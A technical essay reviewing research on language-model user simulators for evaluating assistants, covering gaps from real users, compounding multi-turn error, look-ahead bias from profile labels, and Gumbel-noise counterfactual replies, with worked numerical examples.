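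The choice of simulator also changed the assistant's score. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. That is plausible, but UserLM added demands missing from the original task far more often than the GPT-4o user did, so the score may have dropped partly because the tasks became harder. Testing the assistant with real people on the same 65 tasks would show which score is more realistic.

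### Comparisons with real users

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected about a thousand real conversations in 16 domains, from nutrition to job applications. They gave seven simulators the same tasks and compared the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight dimensions. For feedback, such as praise, complaints and requests to try again, about 45% of GPT-4o-mini's turns would need a different label to match the real distribution, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for UserLM. This share is called the total variation distance. Prompted simulators gave far too much praise. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini wrote more than 400.

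Giving the prompted simulators a persona that suited the task hardly changed the feedback gap and made the simulated users reveal even more about themselves. UserLM was closest to real users overall, partly because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, the source of its training data. But it did not reproduce differences between domains, such as the greater sadness people express when writing songs and poems.

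These gaps reflect differences between assistants as well as simulator error, because the real users had talked to a variety of assistants, while the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini gave better answers than some of the assistants in the log, real users would have praised it more too. Isolating the simulator's error requires comparing real and simulated replies to the same assistant turn.

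*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) avoids this problem by having 451 people do the 165 tasks that researchers normally give to simulated users. Across 31 simulators, the simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration. AI agents also succeeded more often with them than with people.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tests two objectives for training a small language model to predict the next utterance in everyday conversations between people. One is the log-probability of the real reply. The other is a score from a judge model, based on how similar the generated reply is to the real one and how much of the real reply's information it contains.

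The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the average log-probability of real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 when the model could reason in writing before replying. Likelihood training, which maximises the log-probability directly, raised it to −1.72, or −1.24 with reasoning. Two people then compared model replies with real ones for 100 conversations without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's reply 36.5% of the time before training, about 47% after likelihood training and about 50% after likelihood training with reasoning. Replies from models trained on the judge's score never won. With only 100 conversations, the difference between 47% and 50% means little, but the judge-trained models clearly did worse.

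The running example suggests why this happens. Suppose a judge awards a point whenever the simulated reply and the recorded reply both agree with the assistant or both don't. After a flattering turn, a simulator that agrees with probability q scores 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is highest when it always agrees (q = 1). After a neutral turn, it scores highest by never agreeing. A simulator trained perfectly against this judge would therefore put the agreement rate under the reference assistant at 0.10 instead of 0.43. The log-likelihood after a flattering turn, 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), is highest at q = 0.7, because it heavily penalises giving almost no probability to something people do say.

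A simulator can also be useful without reproducing individual replies well. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) examined whether simulated conversations can be used to rank assistants as people do. They had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, to get help with a mathematics problem or to write a document. People rated the assistants after their conversations, and GPT-4o rated them after the simulated ones. Over 27 groups of conversations, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also got a profile of the person it was imitating, covering traits such as message length and how the person gives feedback. GPT-4o had extracted these profiles from the real conversations, which a developer can't do for someone who hasn't had the conversation yet.

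A rank correlation of 0.7 may be good enough for choosing between assistants, but even a perfect correlation would not limit the error in an estimated agreement rate. For example, a simulator that agrees with 0.51 of flattering turns and 0.50 of neutral turns ranks every assistant correctly by agreement, because assistants that flatter more still get higher estimates. It would estimate agreement rates of 0.50 for the reference assistant and 0.51 for the logging assistant.

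Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by the assistants they help to produce. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. Then 283 people did writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with a model prompted to role-play a user beat the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fitted to WildChat users beat the original 58% of the time and the role-play-trained assistant 57% of the time.

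In a further test on an automatic benchmark, using a larger model for the fitted simulator brought a clear gain, but using one for the role-player did not. This is good evidence for fitting user models to real turns. It is weaker evidence that the fitted model produces each kind of reply as often as real users do, since an assistant can learn to handle vague or impatient users from a simulator that produces too many of them.

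### Errors that accumulate over turns

Most of these studies let the simulated user run for several turns, and errors grow along the way because each simulated reply becomes part of the history for the next one. Suppose the assistant gives only neutral turns. A real user agrees with probability 0.7 if she agreed last time and 0.2 if she didn't, which averages out at 0.4 over a long conversation. A simulator is slightly too agreeable in both situations, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. If it starts after a real reply, with agreement at 0.4, its own replies agree at these rates:

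| Simulated reply | Real users | Simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.175 |
| In the long run | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Half of the error in each reply carries over to the next, so the total error in a reply approaches 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.2. A developer who gives the simulator real histories and checks only the next reply will find an error of 0.1 at every turn.

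The error grows at most linearly with the number of simulated replies. Suppose the simulator's distribution over the next reply is within total variation distance ε of the real one, whatever the history. Simulating one user reply then changes the distribution over whole conversations by at most ε, so simulating n replies changes it by at most nε. With ε = 0.1 and five simulated replies, the probability of any event in the conversation could be off by as much as 0.5. The error in the example is smaller because the effect of each reply fades.

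However, the limit assumes that the simulator is equally accurate everywhere. Once a simulated user writes something a real user would not, the simulator has to predict the next reply from a history unlike any in the log, where ε may be larger. The reference assistant also responds to the odd reply, which can take the conversation further from those in the log. Suh and colleagues observed a similar problem with assistants. When they paired two trained assistants with the simulator fitted to WildChat, the one trained with a role-player, which had not encountered replies like the simulator's in training, fell further behind in longer conversations.

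Even when mistakes don't affect later turns, a simulator is less likely to get a whole conversation right than a single turn. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to follow an instruction about what each reply should do, such as accept an answer or correct it. It followed the instruction in 86.6% of single turns, but did so at every turn in only 58% of multi-turn tests.

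Branching late in a recorded conversation leaves fewer replies to simulate, which is why Suh and colleagues suggest short simulations from real openings. However, such simulations estimate the branched reply instead of the average one (0.57 instead of 0.45 in the after-effect example), so branching late can add more error than it removes.

### Right on average, wrong about the change

For estimating replies to a different assistant, the most important property of a simulator is how much its replies change when the assistant's turn changes. A simulator can be wrong about this even if its replies match the log on average. The over-agreeable simulator from the end of the last section is wrong about both the level and the change. The table compares it with two other simulators:

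| | After flattery | After a neutral turn | With the logging assistant | With the reference assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Over-agreeable simulator | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Evenly shifted simulator | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Simulator that matches the logged average | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

A developer who knows about the shift can correct the evenly shifted simulator. Its estimate is 0.10 too high with the logging assistant, where the real rate is known, and subtracting 0.10 from its estimate for the reference assistant gives the correct 0.43. The same correction doesn't work for the over-agreeable simulator. Its estimate is 0.12 too high with the logging assistant, and subtracting that from 0.62 gives 0.50, which is still 0.07 too high. Flattery raises real agreement by 0.3 but the simulator's agreement by only 0.2, so the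 simulator understates how much removing flattery would lower agreement.

The simulator that matches the logged average is more dangerous because it passes the obvious test, reproducing the logged agreement rate of 0.64 exactly. But it estimates a rate of 0.57 under the reference assistant, a drop of 0.07, which is only a third of the real drop of 0.21.

Likelihood would barely reveal the problem either. On the log, this simulator's average log-probability for whether the user agrees is 0.013 lower than a perfect model's, because four fifths of the logged replies follow flattering turns, where the simulator is nearly right. With the reference assistant, where nine tenths of the replies follow neutral turns, the gap is 0.047. Both gaps are tiny compared with the log-probability of a whole reply, which mostly reflects uncertainty about wording and is about −40 for twenty tokens at UserLM's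 perplexity of 7.4. Two user models can therefore have almost the same perplexity and give very different estimates for the reference assistant, so a developer needs to compare simulated and real agreement separately for each kind of assistant turn.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated replies in WildChat conversations where the user had stated a position and the assistant had explicitly challenged or endorsed it. Simulators received the same history as the real user and wrote the next message, and a language model labelled which messages pushed back. In 1,777 conversations with both a real and a simulated reply, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a prompted GPT model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. A developer using Luna would have wrongly concluded that users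 are no more likely to push back when challenged than when endorsed.

Part of the difference may come from labelling. Luna often answered a challenge with "I meant …", and in about half of these messages the simulated user was insisting on the original position. Counting them as pushback shrinks the gap between the real and simulated effects from 12 points to between 5 and 8. Two larger Claude models changed their replies about as much as real users did, or somewhat more, but they pushed back far too often overall. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43% of challenges and 24% of endorsements. A simulator's overall rate of pushback and its sensitivity to the assistant therefore need separate tests.

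Luna's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a language model judged false, real users objected 12% of the time and Luna 58%. In some of these replies, Luna corrected the claim its own character had made. When the assistant correctly challenged a user, real users pushed back 19% of the time and Luna 21%.

If a developer changed a flattering assistant so that it corrected mistakes instead of endorsing them, then on these figures pushback from real users would rise by about 7 points, while Luna would predict a fall of 37 points. The comparison is rough because the endorsements and challenges come from different conversations and were not randomly assigned. But it suggests that a simulator can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size.

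Huang also gave Luna real users' replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna's overall amount of pushback then came closer to that of real users, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges and endorsements. Randomly chosen real replies worked just as well, so Luna apparently learned from the examples how often users object, but not what they object to.

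## Steering a simulated user with labels from the finished conversation

A developer who wants the simulator to behave like a particular user can describe that user to it. For example, a language model might read Nadia's whole recorded conversation and write in a profile that she wants to hear she was right, thinks her sister owes her an apology, and would like help with a text message. The simulator then plays Nadia while the reference assistant replies. But Nadia may have decided that her sister owed her an apology only because the logging assistant praised her. If so, the simulated Nadia starts the new conversation already believing this, even though the reference assistant hasn't praised her.

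The practice is common. The profiles in SimulatorArena came from the conversations they were meant to reproduce, and so did the summaries of users' aims that UserLM received. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write better profiles of this kind. A judge scored each simulated conversation against the recorded one from 1 to 10, and training raised the average score from 3.41 to 4.95. The trained model's profiles more consistently included the requirements users added in later turns and their changes of direction. These details help reconstruct the recorded conversation, but some may be reactions to the original assistant.

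*Controllable User Simulation*, by Tennenholtz and colleagues, studies mathematically and experimentally the error that comes from steering a simulated user with labels from the finished conversation. They call it look-ahead bias, because the simulated user acts on information that became available only later in the recorded conversation.

### How a label distorts the replies

In their simplest example, a shopping assistant recommends item 0 or item 1, and the user buys it or leaves. Users buy 80% of the time when it recommends item 1 and 20% of the time when it recommends item 0. The logging assistant recommended the two equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. An annotator labels these "purchase" and the rest "no purchase", and a simulator learns to write the user's turns given the conversation so far and the label. It learns that users labeled "purchase"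 always buy and users labeled "no purchase" never do.

Now the developer evaluates an assistant that always recommends item 1. She draws each label half the time, as in the logs, and gets a purchase rate of 0.5, but the real rate would be 0.8. An assistant that always recommended item 0 would also get 0.5, although its real rate would be 0.2.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives the size of the error for any assistant π. Let z be the label, and let P_log(z | …) be the probability that a conversation with the logging assistant will end up with that label, given how it has gone so far. For a simulator that has learned its task perfectly,

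P_sim(τ) / P_π(τ) = E_z [ Π_t P_log(z | h_{t−1}, u_t) / P_log(z | h_{t−1}, u_t, a_t) ]

P_sim(τ) is the probability that the simulator and π produce the conversation τ, P_π(τ) is the probability that real users and π do, and the average is over the labels an annotator might give τ. Each fraction divides the label's probability just before an assistant turn by its probability just after. The simulator therefore produces too few conversations in which the assistant's turns made the eventual label more likely, and too many in which they made it less likely. In the example, recommending item 1 raises the probability of a purchase from 0.5 to 0.8, so the fraction is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the real purchase rate of 0.8 by 0.625 gives the simulated rate of 0.5.

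The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Conditioning a user turn on the label multiplies the turn's probability by the label's probability after the turn divided by its probability before the turn. In the log, the assistant's turns also changed the label's probability. The simulator includes the factors for the user's turns but not the assistant's, because the assistant under evaluation generates its turns without regard to the label.

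The right-hand side depends only on the logging assistant, so the error occurs even if the simulator talks to the logging assistant again. In that case the overall purchase rate is correct, at 0.5, but the simulated rate is 0.5 after either item.

In the running example, a label that records whether the user agreed would give an agreement rate of 0.64 for every assistant. Real profiles are vaguer than that. Suppose instead that an annotator calls a user "agreeable" with probability 0.9 if the user's reply agreed with the assistant, and with probability 0.1 if it didn't. About 61% of the logged users get the label. After a neutral turn, a user with the label agrees with probability 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86, and the other probabilities follow in the same way:

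| | Share of users | Agree after flattery | Agree after a neutral turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled agreeable | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Not labelled agreeable | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| All simulated users | 1 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| All real users | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With the logging assistant, this simulator reproduces the logged agreement rate of 0.64. With the reference assistant, it gives 0.56 instead of 0.43. The simulator in the last section that matched the logged average had almost the same probabilities, 0.66 and 0.56. Those were a modelling error, but this simulator has learned every probability in the first two rows correctly, and its error comes only from the label.

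If the developer knew that only 44% of users would be labeled agreeable after talking to the reference assistant, she could correct the estimate by drawing labels in that proportion. But the figure depends on how users would reply to that assistant, which is what she is trying to find out.

### Corrections that grow with every turn

Another possible repair is to weight the simulated conversations. For each simulated user turn, the weight would be

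ρ_t = P_ref(u_t | h_{t−1}, z) / P_log(u_t | h_{t−1}, z)

where the numerator describes users whose conversations with the reference assistant end up with label z, and the denominator describes the simulator, which learned from conversations with the logging assistant. The weight for the user's side of a whole conversation is the product W_T = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T. Theorem 2 concerns the variance of W_T over simulated conversations with the reference assistant. If the variance of ρ_t is at least η at every turn, whatever came before, then

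Var(W_T) ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

The average of ρ_t is always 1, so each turn multiplies the average of W² by at least 1 + η. After T turns, that average is at least (1 + η)^T. Subtracting the squared average of W, which is 1, gives the bound.

Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate η with users who make one of two requests, A or B, equally often. With the logging assistant, request A always succeeds and request B succeeds half the time. A stricter new assistant lowers these rates to 0.5 and 0.1. The label is "success". Among successful conversations in the log, two thirds began with A. With the new assistant, five sixths would. The simulator opens with A two thirds of the time, so ρ is (5/6)/(2/3) = 1.25 for A and (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5 for B. Its variance is

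2/3 × (1.25 − 1)² + 1/3 × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125

If every later turn added as much, the variance of W_T would be at least 0.80 after five turns, 2.25 after ten and 9.5 after twenty.

The paper's abstract describes this as an explosion in the variance of evaluation metrics, which goes further than the theorem. A developer who simply averages the simulated replies never multiplies by W_T, so her estimate doesn't get noisier for this reason. It is biased instead, and a large variance of W_T means that the simulated users are far from the real ones. The paper also treats a change of assistant as a guarantee that η is above zero at every turn, but the example establishes this only for the first. Once the conversation has settled the label, for instance because the user has already bought something, later turns no longer affect its probability and ρ_t is 1. (Weights on the assistant's turns, which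 the reweighting method uses, grow unstable in a similar way.)

### Longer and more demanding simulated users

To look for the bias in practice, Tennenholtz and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a "scenario" for each of a set of multi-turn WildChat conversations. A scenario describes the user's tone, skill and requirements, how the requests developed, and how the assistant behaved. The researchers then fine-tuned a Gemini 2.5 model to write the user's turns given the scenario. The real conversations averaged 4.31 user turns, and the simulated ones averaged 7.37. When a model was prompted with the scenario but not fine-tuned, the average was 8.62.

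The researchers say this happens because the simulated user keeps going until it has covered everything in the scenario. It also asks for more at once. Highly detailed requests appeared in 11.5% of real conversations, 24.5% of those from the fine-tuned simulator and 41.2% of those from the prompted one. In a shopping example from the same paper, a real participant asked for fashionable winter boots, saw some over-the-knee pairs, and only then asked for something shorter. A simulator given a label from the finished conversation opened by asking for black, waterproof, mid-calf boots for under $150.

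A long prompt might simply make a model wordier, so the researchers also told the prompted simulator to keep conversations short. This brought the average down to 4.45 turns, but 38.2% of conversations still had highly detailed requests. A fine-tuned simulator without any label produced them in 11.3% of conversations, almost exactly the real share, which is good evidence that the labels cause this distortion. The evidence that labels also make step-by-step refinement of requests rarer is weaker. Such refinement appeared in 48.4% of real conversations, 28.7% of those from the fine-tuned scenario simulator, and 32.3% of those from the simulator without a label, so most of the shortfall has some other cause. Theorem 1 doesn't predict the direction of either change.

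The simulated users also matched their profiles more closely than the real users the profiles were based on. A judge model scored how well conversations fit the profiles, which described each user's persona and goal. The real conversations got 0.89 and those from the prompted simulator got 0.96.

### Steering without the ending

A developer who only wants the average reply can remove the bias by leaving out the label. A label is still useful for testing an assistant on a certain kind of user, such as one who loses patience quickly. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three ways to do this without look-ahead bias.

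One option is to use only traits that are fixed before the conversation starts, such as age or occupation. If the assistant chooses its turns from the text alone, its choice gives no information about such a trait beyond what the text already gives, and every fraction in Theorem 1 equals 1. Suppose half the users are easygoing and half sceptical, as in the earlier example, and that they agree with a neutral turn with probability 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. A simulator given these labels agrees 40% of the time on average, which is correct for any assistant.

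Such labels are hard to get from a log. The researchers tested the idea with a "cognitive profile" covering traits like expertise and age, but Gemini inferred the profile from the complete conversation. The profile also included the user's tone, with "urgent" and "adversarial" among the options. A user can become adversarial because of what the assistant wrote, so the test doesn't fully separate fixed traits from reactions. The fine-tuned simulator also expressed these traits weakly. Its conversations scored 0.56 for matching the profiles, compared with 0.72 for the real ones.

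A user's other conversations are a better source for these labels. Mehri and colleagues took 147 people with at least two conversations each and simulated one conversation per person, using a description of the user's behaviour drawn from that conversation, from another of the person's conversations, or from a stranger's. With every trained profile writer, the description from the person's other conversation worked slightly better than the stranger's but much worse than the one from the conversation being simulated. The same-conversation description may have done better partly through look-ahead, since it already reflects how the user reacted, and partly because people behave differently in different tasks. The experiment can't separate these two effects. In all three cases, the description of the task still came from the finished conversation.

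A different remedy is a state that changes during the conversation. Before each reply, the simulator writes a short note on the user's mood, mental load and unspoken aims, and then writes the reply to fit. In symbols, it learns

P(z_t, u_t | h_{t−1}) = P(z_t | h_{t−1}) · P(u_t | h_{t−1}, z_t)

where z_t is the state at turn t. The annotator who prepares the training data sees each conversation only up to that turn, so the state can't contain anything the assistant did later. On WildChat, conversations with this simulator averaged 4.78 turns, closer to the real 4.31 than those of any other simulator with a label except the one with the length limit. The paper presents this as resolving the distortions, but 21.1% of its conversations still had highly detailed requests, and users left their task unresolved in 76.8% of them, compared with 85.4% of the real ones. On that last measure it was further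 from real users than any other simulator in the comparison.

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a customer simulator that writes a score for the customer's intent before each reply. Claude produced the scores for its training data with the full dialogue in view. This doesn't bias the simulator if it discards each score after writing the reply, because it has then learned the score and the reply together from the same history. If earlier scores stay in its context, they can carry information about what the logging assistant was going to do next, and the bias returns.

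With a turn-by-turn state, the developer gives up control over how the conversation ends. To regain some control, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest setting the user's starting mood and a rule for how it changes, such as that misunderstandings quickly use up her patience. Whether she ends up frustrated then depends on the assistant. They prove that this removes both problems if the simulator is otherwise perfect.

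The remaining remedy keeps the label but also gives the simulator a description of the assistant, such as its instructions. A user who ends up frustrated with an excellent assistant is probably different from one frustrated with a poor assistant, and a simulator trained on both can learn the difference. This requires logs from many assistants, because with only one the description never changes and the simulator can't learn anything from it.

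A developer can also run an unlabelled simulator with the new assistant many times and keep only the conversations that fit the label from the finished conversation. This is sound in principle, but suitable conversations are rare. Even when researchers picked the best of 512 candidates, the match with the persona was only 0.34, compared with 0.77 for a simulator fine-tuned on the labels.

### Tests with unfamiliar assistants

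For assistants outside the training data, Tennenholtz and colleagues extended *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a collection of shopping conversations between people and AI systems. Paid participants shopped for shoes with 13 assistants that had different instructions. The researchers trained simulators on conversations with nine of them and tested the simulators with the other four: a dry technical expert, a sympathetic listener, an enthusiastic rambler, and a terse assistant limited to 40 words per reply. They measured how much the total number of words a user wrote varied between conversations, and divided the simulated variance by the real one:

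| Simulator | Words per turn with the terse assistant | Variance ratio, 2 turns | Variance ratio, 5 turns | Variance ratio, 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 11.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label from the finished conversation | 25.4 | 1.76 | 4.89 | 7.19 |
| The same, with a description of the assistant | 13.2 | 1.28 | 1.81 | 2.14 |
| Turn-by-turn state | 14.1 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Turn-by-turn state and description | 11.8 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

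The simulator steered with the label clearly does badly with the terse assistant. Its simulated users also expressed negative feelings in 26.8% of those conversations, compared with 11.9% for real users and 12.2% for the simulator with both remedies.

The variance ratios are harder to interpret. Theorem 2 is about the variance of W_T and doesn't mention the number of words, which is used here as a proxy. The simulator with the label wrote about 92 words per conversation with the terse assistant and 28 with the technical expert, while real users wrote about 40 with each. Pooling the four assistants adds such differences to the variance, even if no error compounds from turn to turn. The estimates are also imprecise. For six or more turns, the 95% interval is 1.18 to 16.27 for the label and 0.93 to 1.57 for the two remedies together, so they overlap.

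The researchers also tried to measure W_T directly. They trained one classifier on the logs of the training assistants and another on the logs of the held-out assistants, to predict the final label from part of a conversation. From these predictions they calculated ρ_t for each simulated user turn. With the label, the variance of W_T rose from 0.24 at two turns to 5.14 at five, while with both remedies it rose from 0.02 to 0.05. This measurement is closer to what the theorem describes, and the theorem predicts the growth seen with the label. But for the turn-by-turn simulators the researchers calculated the ratio for the changing states instead of the final label, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. The paper gives the number of training assistants as seven here and nine in the main text.

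Describing the assistant to a simulator that already uses a turn-by-turn state lowered the average with the terse assistant from 14.1 words to 11.8, almost exactly the real figure. In theory, the description should make no difference, because real users react only to the conversation. It probably helps because the simulator generalises imperfectly to unfamiliar assistants.

In a further test, the developer wants to find out how well an assistant calms users down. The researchers gave one simulator the label "ends frustrated" and ran 500 conversations with each of the four held-out assistants. Between 75% and 78% of the simulated users became frustrated, compared with 8% to 13% of real users. The label makes a high rate unsurprising, but the rate also hardly differs between assistants, which is a more serious problem because the test can't identify which one handles users better.

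The researchers then replaced the label with a starting mood and a rule for how quickly patience runs out. With average patience, 10% to 17% of simulated users became frustrated, fairly close to the real rates. With low patience, the rate was 38.6% for the technical expert, 32.4% for the terse assistant, 14.6% for the rambler and 9.8% for the sympathetic listener. These differences are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how impatient real people react to the four assistants, so nobody knows whether the differences are the right size.

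The assistants in all the simulated conversations were also simulated. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 models to imitate the logged assistants, so part of any gap between simulated and real conversations may come from the imitations. Language models also wrote the labels and states. The ConvApparel participants had reported how they felt at each turn, and the states that the turn-by-turn simulator predicted agreed only moderately with these reports, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1. Errors in the training labels did little damage to the variance, however. The variance ratio at five turns was 1.26 after the researchers scrambled 30% of the labels, and 1.31 after they systematically changed 20% of the labels from negative to neutral.

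The same team repeated the main experiments with Qwen3 models as annotator and simulator. On WildChat, the scenario simulator averaged 6.92 turns and the turn-by-turn simulator averaged 5.06. On ConvApparel, the estimated variance of W_T at five turns was 3.81 with the label and 0.11 with both remedies. The effects are therefore not specific to Gemini, although no independent group seems to have replicated them yet.

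## Keeping the same user in both versions of the conversation

The simulators described so far draw a fresh reply from what people in Nadia's situation might write, without using the reply she actually gave. The strictest of the three targets, the individual reply, is what Nadia would have written after a neutral turn, given that she agreed after flattery. Summarising her conversation in a profile isn't enough to recover this reply, because the profile mixes her own traits with her reactions to the logging assistant.

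### Infer, change, predict

Judea Pearl's procedure for such questions starts from a structural causal model, which writes each outcome as a fixed function of its visible causes and some hidden noise. For a reply,

u_{t+1} = f(h_t, ε)

where ε stands for everything about Nadia and the moment that the history leaves out. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, brought the procedure to reinforcement learning with random outcomes. Its three steps are:

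1. Abduction: infer from the recorded history and reply which values of ε are likely.
2. Action: replace the assistant's turn and leave ε alone.
3. Prediction: calculate the reply from the new history and the inferred ε.

In the running example, let ε be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose a user agrees with a flattering turn if ε is below 0.7 and with a neutral turn if ε is below 0.4, which gives the right agreement rates. Nadia agreed after flattery, so her ε is between 0 and 0.7. She would also have agreed with a neutral turn if her ε is below 0.4, which has probability 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.571.

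Suppose instead that users agree with a neutral turn if ε is above 0.6. The agreement rate is still 0.4, but only users with ε between 0.6 and 0.7 agree with both turns, so the probability for Nadia is 0.1/0.7 = 0.143. If each user has two unrelated numbers, one for each kind of turn, her first reply doesn't help predict the other, and the probability is 0.4.

No model that fits the two rates can give a value outside this range. The share of users who would agree with both turns can't exceed 0.4, the share who agree with a neutral turn. It must be at least 0.1, because that 0.4 and the 0.7 who agree after flattery add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 more than all users. Dividing these bounds by 0.7 gives the limits of 0.143 and 0.571.

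| | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would agree with both turns | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Only with the flattering turn | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Only with the neutral turn | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| With neither | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Agree with a neutral turn, among those who agreed after flattery | 0.143 | 0.40 | 0.571 |
| Agree with a neutral turn, among those who did not | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

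Each column is a different coupling, and a randomised trial of any size would fit all three equally well.

### Why the average is unaffected

Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging individual counterfactuals over the log gives the ordinary average outcome under the new policy. For the flattered users in the table, the average agreement rate after a neutral turn is 0.4 both with the most overlap (0.7 × 0.571 + 0.3 × 0) and with the least (0.7 × 0.143 + 0.3 × 1). A developer who wants only the average can therefore skip the coupling.

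Inferring ε from a finished reply doesn't cause look-ahead bias either, because, unlike a label such as "agreeable", ε has the same distribution whichever assistant turn the user read.

The proof assumes that the user model is correct, and conditioning on the recorded reply does not reliably repair a model that is wrong. The over-agreeable simulator from earlier agrees with 0.8 of flattering turns and 0.6 of neutral ones. With the most overlap, it predicts that 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the users who agreed after flattery would also have agreed with a neutral turn. Since 70% of real users agreed after flattery, the estimated agreement rate for neutral turns is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which is closer to the true 0.4 than the 0.6 the simulator gives without the recorded replies. But for the simulator that matched the logged average, with rates of 0.66 and 0.56, the same calculation gives 0.59, which is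 worse than its original 0.56.

### Gumbel noise for a language model

A language model doesn't come with a function f. It provides a probability for each possible next token, and any method of drawing a token with those probabilities will do. The Gumbel-max trick is one such method. For each token v in the vocabulary, draw a number r_v evenly between 0 and 1 and turn it into Gumbel noise, g_v = −log(−log r_v). Then choose

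argmax_v [ log p(v | context) + g_v ]

that is, the token whose log-probability plus noise is highest. Each token wins with exactly the probability p(v | context). All the randomness is now in the noise, so the same noise can be used again after the context changes.

For a recorded reply, the noise is unknown, because Nadia didn't draw any. Ravfogel and colleagues infer it by "hindsight Gumbel sampling", which constructs noise that would have made the model write the recorded text. Applied to a reply, their algorithm works as follows:

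1. Run the user model on the recorded history and the reply up to the current token, to get the log-probabilities for that position.
2. Draw the winning score, which belongs to the recorded token, from a standard Gumbel distribution.
3. For every other token, draw a score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability, and cut off at the winning score so that the recorded token stays on top.
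4. Subtract each token's log-probability from its score. What remains is its noise.
5. Repeat this for every position in the reply.
6. Replace the assistant's turn and generate a new reply token by token, adding the stored noise for each position to the new log-probabilities. If the new reply outlasts the recorded one, draw fresh noise.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and Nadia's recorded reply to the flattering turn was "Right". One run might look like this:

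| | Right | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after flattery | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability | −0.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| Score drawn in hindsight | 0.50 | −0.10 | −1.50 |
| Noise | 0.86 | 1.51 | 0.80 |
| Probability after a neutral turn | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Log-probability | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| New score | −0.06 | 0.59 | −0.81 |

In this run "Maybe" wins, so the simulated Nadia would have said "Maybe". If the hindsight score for "Maybe" had been −1.20 instead of −0.10, its new score would have been −0.51 and "Right" would have won again. Over many runs, the answer is "Right" 57% of the time, "Maybe" 29% and "No" 14%.

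The figure for "Right" equals the upper limit of 0.571 because Oberst and Sontag designed their model to have a property they call counterfactual stability. If the recorded outcome was i, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if the change of action multiplied the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. For two possible outcomes, they prove that stability implies monotonicity, which means that nobody's reply moves against the average effect. In the running example, nobody would agree with the neutral turn but not with the flattering one. The column with the most overlap shows this case.

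They argue for stability on the grounds that other mechanisms give strange answers. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and a different action changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. One mechanism lays the probabilities end to end and picks a random point on the line. If the second outcome occurred, then under this mechanism the different action would have led to the third, even though that action made the third outcome less likely and left the second as likely as before. If the outcomes are listed in another order, the answer becomes the fourth outcome instead.

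Ravfogel and colleagues add that if a choice among more than two options comes from fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. This makes the Gumbel model a natural choice for a language model, but it isn't evidence that people choose words this way. Stability may also be wrong for users, because it rules out people who dislike flattery and agree only if the assistant's turn is neutral, and some users may well be like that.

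The estimate also depends on how the vocabulary divides up the replies. The figure of 0.571 comes from treating agreement as one choice, but real users can agree in different words. Suppose "Right" falls from 0.65 to 0.10 when the turn becomes neutral, "Fair" rises from 0.05 to 0.30, and "No" rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The agreement rates are still 0.7 and 0.4, but the Gumbel model gives 0.53 because some users who said "No" after flattery would have said "Fair".

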